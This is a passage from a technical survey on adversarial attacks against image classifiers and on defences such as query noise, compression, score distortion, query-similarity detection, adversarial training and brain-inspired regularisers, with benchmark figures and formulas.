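The standard way to attack a random defence is to repeat each query and average the answers. In the flat-boundary calculation, the noise in the average becomes as small as the effect of a SimBA step after about 2nσ²/ε² repeats. At σ = 0.02 and ε = 0.2, this takes about 60 repeats on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on ImageNet. The measurements fit this pattern. With 10,000 queries in total, making each query ten times instead of once lowered SimBA's failure rate from 65.0% to 39.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 89.1% to 86.9% on ImageNet.

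An attacker who sees only labels can repeat each query and take the most common answer. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with noise at σ = 0.01, and concluded that repetition doesn't help when the total number of queries is the same. Their results support this when the total is small. With 10,000 queries, the attack's success rate was 18.2% with five repeats and 22.7% with none. But with 200,000 queries, it was 46.6% with twenty repeats and 31.0% with none. The defence makes the attack need many more queries, but an attacker who can make them can still make progress.

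Transfer FGSM doesn't compare the results of different queries, so query noise has little to disrupt. In the earlier linear example, the boundary was 0.5 from the image. If the attacker makes the perturbation 5% longer than necessary, the image lands about 0.025 past the boundary, and noise with σ = 0.01 then restores the correct label less than 1% of the time. Byun and colleagues don't expect their defence to stop transfer attacks. Used alone, it also failed against an attack that combined queries with gradients from two substitute networks.

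Adding a little random noise to the input as a defence also has little effect on the Gaussian noise test. The variances of independent noise add, so if the test uses noise with σ = 0.1 and the defender adds noise with σ = 0.01, the combined noise has σ ≈ 0.1005.

### Rounding, smoothing and compression

Some defenders clean up each image before classifying it. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested three such defences against SimBA, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack: rounding pixels to 16 brightness values, replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, and compressing the image as a JPEG at quality 75. They conclude that such steps can significantly reduce the attacks' effectiveness. However, they ran the Boundary Attack for at most 1,000 iterations, far short of convergence, which made the test easier for the defences.

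Rounding to i bits replaces a pixel value x between 0 and 1 with

round( x · (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With 4 bits, the permitted brightness values are 17 levels apart. A pixel can rise from 4 to 8 and still round to 0, so rounding erases many small perturbations made on another system. But a pixel that rises from 8 to 9 rounds to 17 instead of 0. An attacker who queries the defended system can look for such pixels, where rounding enlarges the perturbation, and the Boundary Attack can do this from labels alone.

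The effect of rounding on SimBA depends on the search directions. A single-pixel step of 0.2 changes a pixel by 51 levels, so the change survives rounding. On a 224 by 224 picture, a step of the same size along a cosine wave changes each pixel by less than half a level. If the original image contains only whole brightness levels, rounding restores it, the score stays the same, and SimBA-DCT discards every direction. The attacker can fix this with a longer step.

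JPEG compression, by contrast, is more vulnerable to changes made of broad, smooth patterns. It represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 waves and rounds the strength of each wave, much more coarsely for fine patterns than for broad ones. At quality 75, it typically rounds the broadest waves to multiples of about 5 to 10 and the finest to multiples of about 50. Changing one grayscale pixel by 51 levels alters the strength of each wave by only about 6, so compression removes much of the fine detail in the change. It can't remove the broad waves without visibly damaging the picture. An attacker can therefore restrict the search to low frequencies, as SimBA-DCT does, and make each step large enough to survive the rounding. A transfer attacker can likewise smooth the perturbation before sending it.

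Low frequencies are less useful against query noise. With noise of σ = 0.001, SimBA-DCT succeeded more often than pixel-based SimBA, but it had a similar lead without any defence. Both kept about 70% of their original success rate.

Rounding pixel values can also make a classifier more robust on some datasets. Tramèr and colleagues found that turning every MNIST pixel black or white gives robustness similar to adversarial training. On ImageNet, rounding and compression did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise.

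### Scores that mislead the attacker

A service can also return the correct label with altered scores. Most score-based attacks try to reduce the gap between the score of the original label and its strongest rival. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the possible gaps into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one:

reported gap = 2⌊g/τ⌋τ + τ − g

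where g is the true gap and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, true gaps of 8 and 7 become reported gaps of 10 and 11. A step that really reduces the gap from 8 to 7 seems to increase it, so the attacker rejects it.

However, an attacker can try accepting increases instead. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to switch direction whenever it stopped making progress. This reduced accuracy under attack from 73.4% to 22.2% for this version of AAA, and from 52.4% to 36.8% for a second version that replaces the straight lines with a sine wave.

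Their own Dashed Line Defense cuts each interval into narrow strips. Let b be the start of the interval, and h a constant between 0 and 1. The reported gap alternates from strip to strip between

b + hτ + (1 − h)(g − b)

and

b + hτ − h(g − b)

The first line rises with the true gap and the second falls. Suppose τ = 6, h = 0.3, and the attacker's image has a true gap of 8 in a falling strip, so its reported gap is 7.2. A better image with a true gap of 7 has a reported gap of 8.5 or 7.5, depending on its strip. Both are higher than 7.2, so an attacker who accepts only decreases is stuck. Accepting increases doesn't help for long, because it leads to a similar trap on the rising line.

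Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary score-based attack escapes with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

for a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. Here p is the probability of using the rising line, and ε limits how much one step can change the gap. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 1 in 2,048. With ε = 3 it is 1 in 2, so the guarantee depends on small steps. SimBA should therefore be easy to trap, although the experiments used only Square Attack. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it originally classified correctly. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.05 and send 2,500 queries.

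| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Query noise, σ = 0.01 | AAA, straight lines | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accept some worse steps at random | 36.4% | 52.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept fewer worse steps over time | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat 60.9%, the lowest accuracy in the last column, as the defence's result against adaptive attackers. But the tactic that produced it is very weak, leaving 58.1% accuracy on the undefended network, where ordinary Square Attack left 1.6%. The experiment therefore shows that the defence withstands these four tactics, but doesn't establish that accuracy would stay at 60.9% under a well-designed adaptive attack.

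Javeri and colleagues choose the altered scores by calculation. Their gradient confusion defence uses the network's own gradients to find probabilities that would send an attacker in a misleading direction. If f is the true gap between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the reported one, the defence tries to minimise

∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

while keeping the label and limiting the total change in the probabilities. The calculation adds about 15% to the running time. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 87.8% to 4.2% under an L2 limit and from 99.4% to 30.7% under an L-infinity limit. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the L-infinity rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%.

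The measured errors in direction are too small to fully explain such large effects. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the altered scores was on average only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. An attacker who followed a direction 28 degrees off would still make 88% of the possible progress per step, as long as the loss was roughly linear. At that angle, a search with very small steps would make a wrong comparison about 16% of the time. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't show what causes the protection.

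The adaptive tests of the defence are also inconclusive. One attack averaged ten answers and succeeded on 24.0% of images, but averaging can't help much because the defence always gives the same answer to the same image. The other attack reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than ordinary Square Attack had done on the same type of transformer, so neither shows the defence's worst case.

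Users also receive the altered scores, so a doctor or a program that relies on the confidence values would get misleading ones. The absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 per ImageNet picture on average, out of a possible 2, although the nominal limit was 0.5.

Because neither defence changes any labels, the Boundary Attack works exactly as before. An attacker can ignore the scores, and modern label-only attacks make this practical. At the pixel limit used in the Dashed Line experiments, RayS fooled about nine in ten ImageNet pictures with 1,000 queries, whereas attacks using the distorted scores failed on most pictures even with 2,500. The two results come from different networks, but the defender should test label-only attacks before claiming that distorted scores protect the service.

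### Detecting similar queries

Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, and a service can look for this pattern. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, computes short codes (hashes) from small parts of each image and compares them with those from earlier queries. It stores the codes from all users together, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it. But harmless pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera, can also be similar.

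*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second detection stage to reduce false alarms. Once the detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it checks whether the score of the first image's label follows a pattern over time. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so successive scores tend to be related. Camera frames showed no such pattern in the paper's tests.

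They hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. Each cell gives the share of attack queries detected, followed by the share of harmless queries flagged:

| Attack and dataset | Blacklight, default settings | Two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 28% | 100%, 0% |
| Boundary Attack, ImageNet | 83%, 49% | 98%, 9% |
| SimBA, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 47% | 100%, 0% |
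| SimBA, ImageNet | 87%, 46% | 100%, 7% |

A false alarm rate of 7% would still mean 70,000 flagged images for every million harmless ones, although few services receive as many near-identical pictures as this test contained. The second stage also distinguishes random noise from an attacker's search. In a separate test, Blacklight flagged 97 of 100 sequences of noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 76 of 100 on ImageNet, while the two-stage detector flagged none.

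Attackers can adapt by making their queries look less alike to the detector. Lee and colleagues tested a published method for doing this on 20 images per dataset, with up to 50,000 queries each. On ImageNet, it got past Blacklight in 55% of attempts with the Boundary Attack and 35% with HopSkipJump. It never got past the first stage of the new detector, because it had to change the queries so much that the search no longer worked. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. There are also other ways to evade Blacklight, and the new detector might not resist them.

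Detection also takes about 20 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet. That is early enough to stop the original Boundary Attack and most runs of SimBA, but the fastest label-only and score-based attacks often succeed on ImageNet within 50 queries. Attackers who combine queries with substitute models may need only a handful, too few for a detector that needs 15 queries before it can flag an attack. Transfer FGSM needs only one query, to submit the finished image.

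## Does adversarial training protect against all four?

Multi-step adversarial training is meant to remove misclassified images that lie close to the original. Defences that hide information leave those images in place, where a different kind of search may still find them. Adversarially trained networks usually do better than ordinary ones on all four tests, but they improve most against the kind and size of change used in training.

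### Training on the worst change an attack can find

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit.
2. Run ten steps of PGD from there, moving every pixel value by 2 levels at each step.
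3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and go on to the next batch.

The attack starts from scratch on each batch and uses the network's current parameters, so it searches for whatever weaknesses remain. The recipe uses the TRADES loss to balance accuracy on attacked images against accuracy on clean ones. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

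In the minimax formula for adversarial training, the inner maximum matters because it limits every other attack too. If an attack of any kind returns a permitted change δ_A, then

L(θ, x + δ_A, y) ≤ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

If the classifier still labels an image correctly under the worst permitted change, no attack limited to permitted changes can succeed on that image, whether the attacker searches for δ_A with gradients, scores, labels or a substitute model.

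However, PGD only estimates this maximum, so training can lower the estimate without lowering the maximum itself. One-step training sometimes produces a network whose gradient doesn't lead the attack to the worst perturbation. Taking ten steps from a random start makes this much less likely, because the attack can follow a curved loss surface, but doesn't rule it out.

The linear classifier from the comparison of the four tests shows what a more distant boundary does. Here the distance doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, with the weight still spread over all 1,024 pixels:

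| Test | Boundary at 0.5 | Boundary at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1% errors | σ = 0.215 | σ = 0.43 |
| Transfer FGSM, 60% agreement | ε = 0.078 | ε = 0.156 |
| SimBA, step 0.2 | 120 queries, L2 1.8 | 240 queries, L2 2.5 |
| Boundary Attack, converged | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |

Every row improves, whereas distorting the scores would affect only SimBA.

Real training gives a weaker assurance because it covers only the permitted region. Of the four tests, only transfer FGSM with ε up to 8 levels is certain to stay inside it. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 typically changes a pixel value by about 25 levels. Pixel-based SimBA leaves the region with its first accepted step, which changes one value by 51 levels, and the Boundary Attack doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. Results on these three tests improve only if the decision boundary also moves farther from the image in places the training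 attack did not search.

### Results across attack families

Djilani and colleagues measured how much adversarial training helps against modern black-box attacks, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and allowing changes of up to 4 levels. The transfer attacks used ordinary substitutes. BASES, the attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, and TREMBA combine substitutes with queries to the target. Square Attack and SignFlip made at most 1,000 queries each. The study did not include SimBA or the Boundary Attack, but Square Attack uses only scores, as SimBA does, and SignFlip uses only labels, as the Boundary Attack does.

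The table gives success rates. The two trained ResNets had standard adversarial training. Swin-L is a much larger transformer whose designers added pretraining, heavy data augmentation and other refinements.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained ResNet-18 | Trained ResNet-50 | Trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum FGSM, transfer | 57.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| LGV, transfer | 90.1% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
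| BASES | 81.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | over 40% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoAttack | – | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Standard adversarial training was enough to stop nearly all the transfer attacks. Square Attack remained by far the most effective black-box method, as expected, since it needs no substitute model and can adapt to the target's scores.

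AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes white-box ones, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.8% of images, so at least that many have a misclassified neighbour within 4 levels. Square Attack found one for 16.1% of images, and LGV for only 2.9%. Adversarial training therefore left fewer images vulnerable and made the remaining weaknesses harder for Square Attack and LGV to find, though a better attack could still find them.

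More computation alone did not help the existing attacks much. When Djilani and colleagues gave TREMBA four times its normal budget against the trained ResNet-50, its success rate rose from 3.6% to 5.2%.

The limit of 1,000 queries may explain part of the large gap between Square Attack and AutoAttack. With 20,000 queries, the score-based NATTACK did about as well as a white-box attack on Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

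### A robust substitute changes the result

The attacks in the table computed their gradients on normally trained networks, which suits targets trained the same way. Djilani and colleagues repeated the tests with adversarially trained substitute networks. Against Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies the substitute's internal connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The average gain across attacks and adversarially trained targets was about 6.4 percentage points.

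Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered attack success rates by 35 points on average. This supports the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' transfer FGSM test made their ordinary network look more robust than it was, because the test used an adversarially trained substitute.

Gradient directions help explain both effects. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of adversarially trained targets agreed more with those of adversarially trained substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. LGV gained little from a robust substitute because it first retrains the substitute at a high learning rate, which removes the robustness. All ten LGV models that the researchers checked had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten GHOST models kept 51.5% on average.

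With robust substitutes, BASES fooled Swin-L on about 12.5% of images at best, which Djilani and colleagues consider a limited threat. But AutoAttack, with full access to the network, fooled it on only 26%. BASES succeeded almost half as often as that, and ten times as often as it had with ordinary substitutes. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could try both kinds of substitute.

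Combining an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one can also make a defence more vulnerable to transfer attacks. One model in the study did this to recover clean accuracy. AutoAttack succeeded less often against it than against any other model (25.5%), but momentum FGSM fooled it on 2.0% of images, compared with 0.6% for Swin-L and 1.3% for the small adversarially trained ResNet-18. This is probably because its ordinary half resembles the attackers' substitute models.

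### The best current results and their cost

RobustBench tests defences with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. It ranks each defence by its lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, classified 73.71% of test images correctly under attack, with changes of up to 8 levels, and 93.68% without an attack. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack and 87.14% without. An ordinary network on the list scores 0% under attack and 94.78% without.

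Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for the other main benchmarks and compared them with the best ordinary classifiers:

| Benchmark | Limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8 levels | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
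| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The last three rows may be too optimistic because they all belong to networks with MeanSparse, an operation that filters a network's internal features after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to the record network seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a more useful approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse. A safer figure for ImageNet is the 59.56% scored by the most robust network in Djilani and colleagues' comparison, a Swin-L without MeanSparse.

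How much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the comparison. The record-holding adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench, but it is larger and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel compared 90 robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, 4.0 with the L2 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The baselines come from different papers and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of adversarial training.

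### When the attacker uses a different kind of change

Training against one kind of perturbation can make a network weaker against another. For a linear classifier whose weights w have an L2 size of 1, let d be the distance to the boundary in L2. The distance is d divided by the sum of the absolute weights when measured in L-infinity, and d divided by the largest absolute weight when measured in L1, the sum of all absolute pixel changes. The three distances satisfy

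d∞ · d₁ ≤ d₂²

The two linear classifiers described earlier both have an L2 distance of 0.5. The first, which uses all 1,024 pixels, has an L-infinity distance of 0.016 and an L1 distance of 16. The second, which uses 64 pixels, has an L-infinity distance of 0.063 and an L1 distance of 4. Training against L-infinity changes favours the second because it is four times as robust to them. But an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot needs only a quarter of the total change that the first would require. Improving both distances beyond this limit requires moving the boundary farther away in L2.

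The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which did badly against L2 changes and randomly blackened pixels, behaves somewhat like this. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford and colleagues tried two further random changes. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the ordinary one on slightly warped digits (93.2% against 89.5%). It was less accurate (47.1% against 63.3%) when they added noise made only of the 100 patterns that account for most of the variation between MNIST images.

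MNIST is an extreme case because thresholding works so well on its images. On CIFAR-10, training against L-infinity changes also increased the L2 distance to the nearest error PGD could find. On natural images, protection against one kind of change extends to others to some extent, but testing one kind can't replace testing another.

Broader evaluations give similar results. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses its own testing tool to estimate a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models face several kinds of perturbation. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. This result depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks allowed,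 but it shows that average robustness across attacks is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who can choose among them.

Adversarial training also protects less as the permitted change grows. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising the limit from 4 to 16 levels increased LGV's success rate from 2.9% to 15.5% and TREMBA's from 3.6% to 32.7%. TREMBA's rate at 16 levels was still far below the 99.8% it reached against the ordinary network.

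### Better in noise, worse in fog

Photographs can also go wrong without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on a standard set of image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels:

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
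| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy across all the corruptions in the comparison from 76.3% to 80.9%, mostly by improving accuracy on images with noise or damaged fine detail.

Under the most severe contrast corruption, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained network 55.3%. In the thickest fog, they were 76.6% and 44.2% accurate. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images explains only a small part of these gaps. At the mildest contrast setting, it trailed the ordinary network by 8 points, about the same as on clean images, but at the most severe setting it trailed by 30.

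This may be because the network has learned to ignore faint differences. If contrast drops to a fifth, an edge with a brightness difference of 40 levels keeps only 8, which is as much as the training attack could add or remove. Training on noise had a similar side effect. A network trained with σ = 0.1 was 91.8% accurate under shot noise but only 19.4% at the most severe contrast setting. A defender who expects fog or poor lighting should therefore test for them directly, because accuracy under noise doesn't guarantee accuracy in those conditions.

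### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious reply to the mismatch between norms is to train against all of them. For each image, the defender runs separate attacks with L1, L2 and L-infinity limits and trains on the most damaging result:

min over θ of the average of [ max over p in {1, 2, ∞} of max over δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If each attack takes the same number of steps, this roughly triples the computation needed to find the training perturbations. The defender also has to choose three limits, and the linear example shows that these can conflict. At a fixed L2 distance, a classifier can spread its weights to resist sparse changes or concentrate them to resist small changes everywhere, but it can't maximize its resistance to both.

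Talluri lists worst-case robustness to several attacks as the field's most important open problem and proposes training of this kind, but hasn't tested it. Dai and colleagues took another approach in 2025, training a network further as new attacks appear while trying to preserve its resistance to the old ones. Their experiments covered more than 100 combinations of attacks, but the method doesn't guarantee protection against types of attack left out of training.

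### More data and larger networks

More data and larger networks have produced much of the progress on CIFAR-10. In RobustBench results from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020), additional training images raised one architecture's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks of increasing size on the same 100 million synthetic images, and their robust accuracies were 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%.

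Bartoldson and colleagues turned this trend into a formula. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the loss on test images with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. With good synthetic images, the best way to use ten times as much computation was a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With poor images, it paid to put more of the computation into the network and less into data.

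Networks trained by these rules matched the previous CIFAR-10 record with 20% less training computation, and beat it by about three points with more computation. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The record network needed a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates a long way and assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better algorithm could change it considerably.

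Part of the remaining 10% may be due to the attacked images rather than the networks. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer recognised one horse as a horse. RobustBench counts a network as fooled if it gives such a picture a different label, even though a person might agree with the new label.

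## Why did brain-inspired regularisers help on three tests and fail on SimBA?

Brain-inspired regularisers are penalties added to the training loss that push a network to represent ordinary images more as an animal's visual system does. They are meant to make the network robust without attacking it during training, whereas adversarial training attacks it afresh on every batch of images.

### Copying similarities from the mouse brain

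Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed 5,100 grayscale ImageNet photographs to awake mice. They recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. The responses to photograph i form a list of numbers, one per neuron. The researchers gave reliable neurons more weight, subtracted the average response to all photographs and scaled the list to length 1. If eᵢ is the result, the similarity of two photographs is

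Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ

which is close to 1 when the two photographs excite the same neurons and close to 0 when their responses are unrelated.

Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the mice saw most photographs only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and calculated the similarities from its predictions. For 100 photographs that the mice had seen ten times each, similarities from single viewings correlated at 0.39 with the averages over repeated viewings, while the predicted similarities correlated at 0.73.

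The researchers then trained an image classifier, a ResNet-18, on grayscale CIFAR-10 with the loss

L = L_task + α · L_sim

L_sim = ( arctanh Sᵢⱼ(network) − arctanh Sᵢⱼ(mouse) )²

L_task is the usual classification loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the penalty is far larger for a gap between 0.90 and 0.99 than for one between 0.10 and 0.19. The network's own similarities combine those from five of its layers, using weights learned during training. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on a single early layer, so the penalty mostly acts on the first stages of processing.

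At the highest noise level tested, the penalised network was about 50% accurate and an ordinary one about 20%. The table gives the median sizes of the smallest perturbations that attacks found. The target similarities for the controls came from a shuffled version of the mouse data and from VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier.

| Source of the target similarities | Median L2 size | Median L-infinity size |
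|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.11 | 0.0030 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.11 | 0.0028 |
| Mouse cortex | 0.13 | 0.0034 |

The L2 figures come from a white-box relative of the Boundary Attack that uses gradients to follow the decision boundary, so they are better evidence about the distance to the boundary than a label-only search would give. They show a gain of about 44%. But assigning the similarities to the wrong pairs of photographs still produced half of that gain, so much of the effect may come from having a similarity penalty at all, regardless of which photographs the mice saw as similar.

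The gain is also small in absolute terms. A perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.0034 is less than one brightness level out of 256. Li and colleagues report 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, more than eight times as much.

### Replacing the mouse with pixels

Few machine-learning groups can record from thousands of neurons, so Attias and colleagues looked for a substitute. They found that the V1 similarities correlated strongly with similarities calculated directly from the pixels. They wrote each image as a list of brightness values, subtracted the mean, scaled the list to length 1 and took the dot product of each pair of lists. They first used these pixel similarities as targets in place of the mouse data.

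The V1 similarities showed the same pattern as the pixel similarities but with more contrast, so the researchers exaggerated the pixel values with a threshold Th between 0 and 1:

target = 1 if Sᵢⱼ(pixel) > Th

target = −1 if Sᵢⱼ(pixel) < −Th

target = 0 otherwise

Three images with four pixels each show what this does. After subtraction of the mean, let them be

A = (0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4)

B = (0.2, 0.4, −0.2, −0.4)

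C = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.4)

With Th = 0.8, the value used for CIFAR-10, the targets are:

| Pair | Pixel similarity | Thresholded target |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0 |

The penalty now pushes the network to represent A and B identically and C as unrelated to both. A photographic negative of A would have a similarity of −1 to A and a target of −1.

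In practice the targets stay slightly inside 1 and −1, because arctanh is infinite at those values. Suppose the target for A and B is 0.999 and the network's similarities equal the pixel similarities. The penalty is then 5.4 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.10 for B and C. A pair above the threshold therefore influences the network much more than a pair below it, although pairs of unrelated photographs seldom reach 0.8.

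In Attias and colleagues' interpretation, the penalty treats similar images as adversarial versions of each other. The comparison is loose, because two photographs with a similarity of 0.8 usually differ much more, and in different ways, than an image and its adversarial version. Still, a network that gives both photographs the same early representation must ignore many pixel differences.

The method takes little compute and can work with few images. Each training step needs two extra forward passes per pair of images, and the researchers normally used 16 pairs. Their 5,000 regularisation images provide about 12.5 million pairs, but even 100 images gave a meaningful gain. Other groups have also regularised models without using recordings. Bansal and Kancharla's *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* uses a computational model of the lateral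 geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

### Results on the four tests

Like the mouse study, the main experiments of Attias and colleagues used a ResNet-18 that classifies grayscale CIFAR-10, with grayscale ImageNet pictures for the penalty. They trained seven networks for each pixel-based version and compared them with five mouse-regularised networks. The entries describe the change from an ordinary network.

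| Test | Raw pixel similarity | Thresholded pixel similarity | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Modest gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Transfer FGSM | No consistent gain | Gain | Gain |
| Boundary Attack, 50 steps | Modest gain | Gain | Gain |
| SimBA | – | No gain | No gain |

The thresholded version did about as well as the mouse version on noise, transfer FGSM and the Boundary Attack, so the benefit didn't require neural data. Both versions failed on SimBA, which suggests that they work in a similar way. The gains on the other three tests also appeared with other training sets, including MNIST and colour CIFAR-100.

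Attias and colleagues accept a version of the penalty if it improves accuracy under heavy distortion and keeps at least 90% of the ordinary network's clean accuracy. If the ordinary network is 90% accurate, the regularised one may fall to 81%. They suggest screening values of α and Th with a quick Gaussian noise test, because results on different attacks tended to be correlated. An earlier version of the paper called the behaviour consistent across all attacks, but the only attack it included that queried the target was the Boundary Attack. SimBA is an exception to that pattern, and a noise test can't reveal the penalty's failure on it.

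### Low frequencies

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) proposed that brain-inspired networks are more robust partly because they rely more on low frequencies (the broad patterns in an image) and less on high frequencies (the fine detail).

To test this, they combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class, and varied the frequency that divided the two. Raising this dividing frequency made the hybrid image contain more of the first picture and less of the second. An ordinary network was equally likely to choose either label when the dividing frequency was 53% of the highest frequency along one axis of the pixel grid. For a mouse-regularised network the figure was 37%, so it needed less of the first picture to prefer that picture's label.

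The smallest adversarial perturbations changed too, becoming coarser. Their half-power frequency, below which half of a perturbation's squared size lies, fell from 0.442 cycles per pixel for the ordinary network to 0.316 for the mouse-regularised one. A wave at the half-power frequency therefore repeated every 3.2 pixels instead of every 2.3. White noise, which contains all frequencies equally, has a half-power frequency of about 0.40, so the ordinary network's perturbations were finer than noise and the regularised network's were coarser.

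The perturbations also became larger. With targeted white-box attacks, the average smallest L-infinity change rose from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness levels.

Attias and colleagues found a similar shift for their pixel-based penalty. In Boundary Attacks of 10,000 steps, the perturbations that fooled the regularised networks contained relatively more low-frequency change. On a standard set of corrupted images, these networks improved most on corruptions with a lot of fine detail, such as noise.

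If relying on low frequencies makes a network robust, then blurring every image should also work, without brain data or a regularisation penalty. Li and colleagues (2023) put a fixed blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of an ordinary ResNet-18 and trained the two together on colour CIFAR-10. The network kept about 90% accuracy on clean images and was about as robust as several networks designed for robustness. Because the blur changed only the frequencies the network could use, this result is stronger evidence that low frequencies explain the robustness than the correlation with half-power frequency is.

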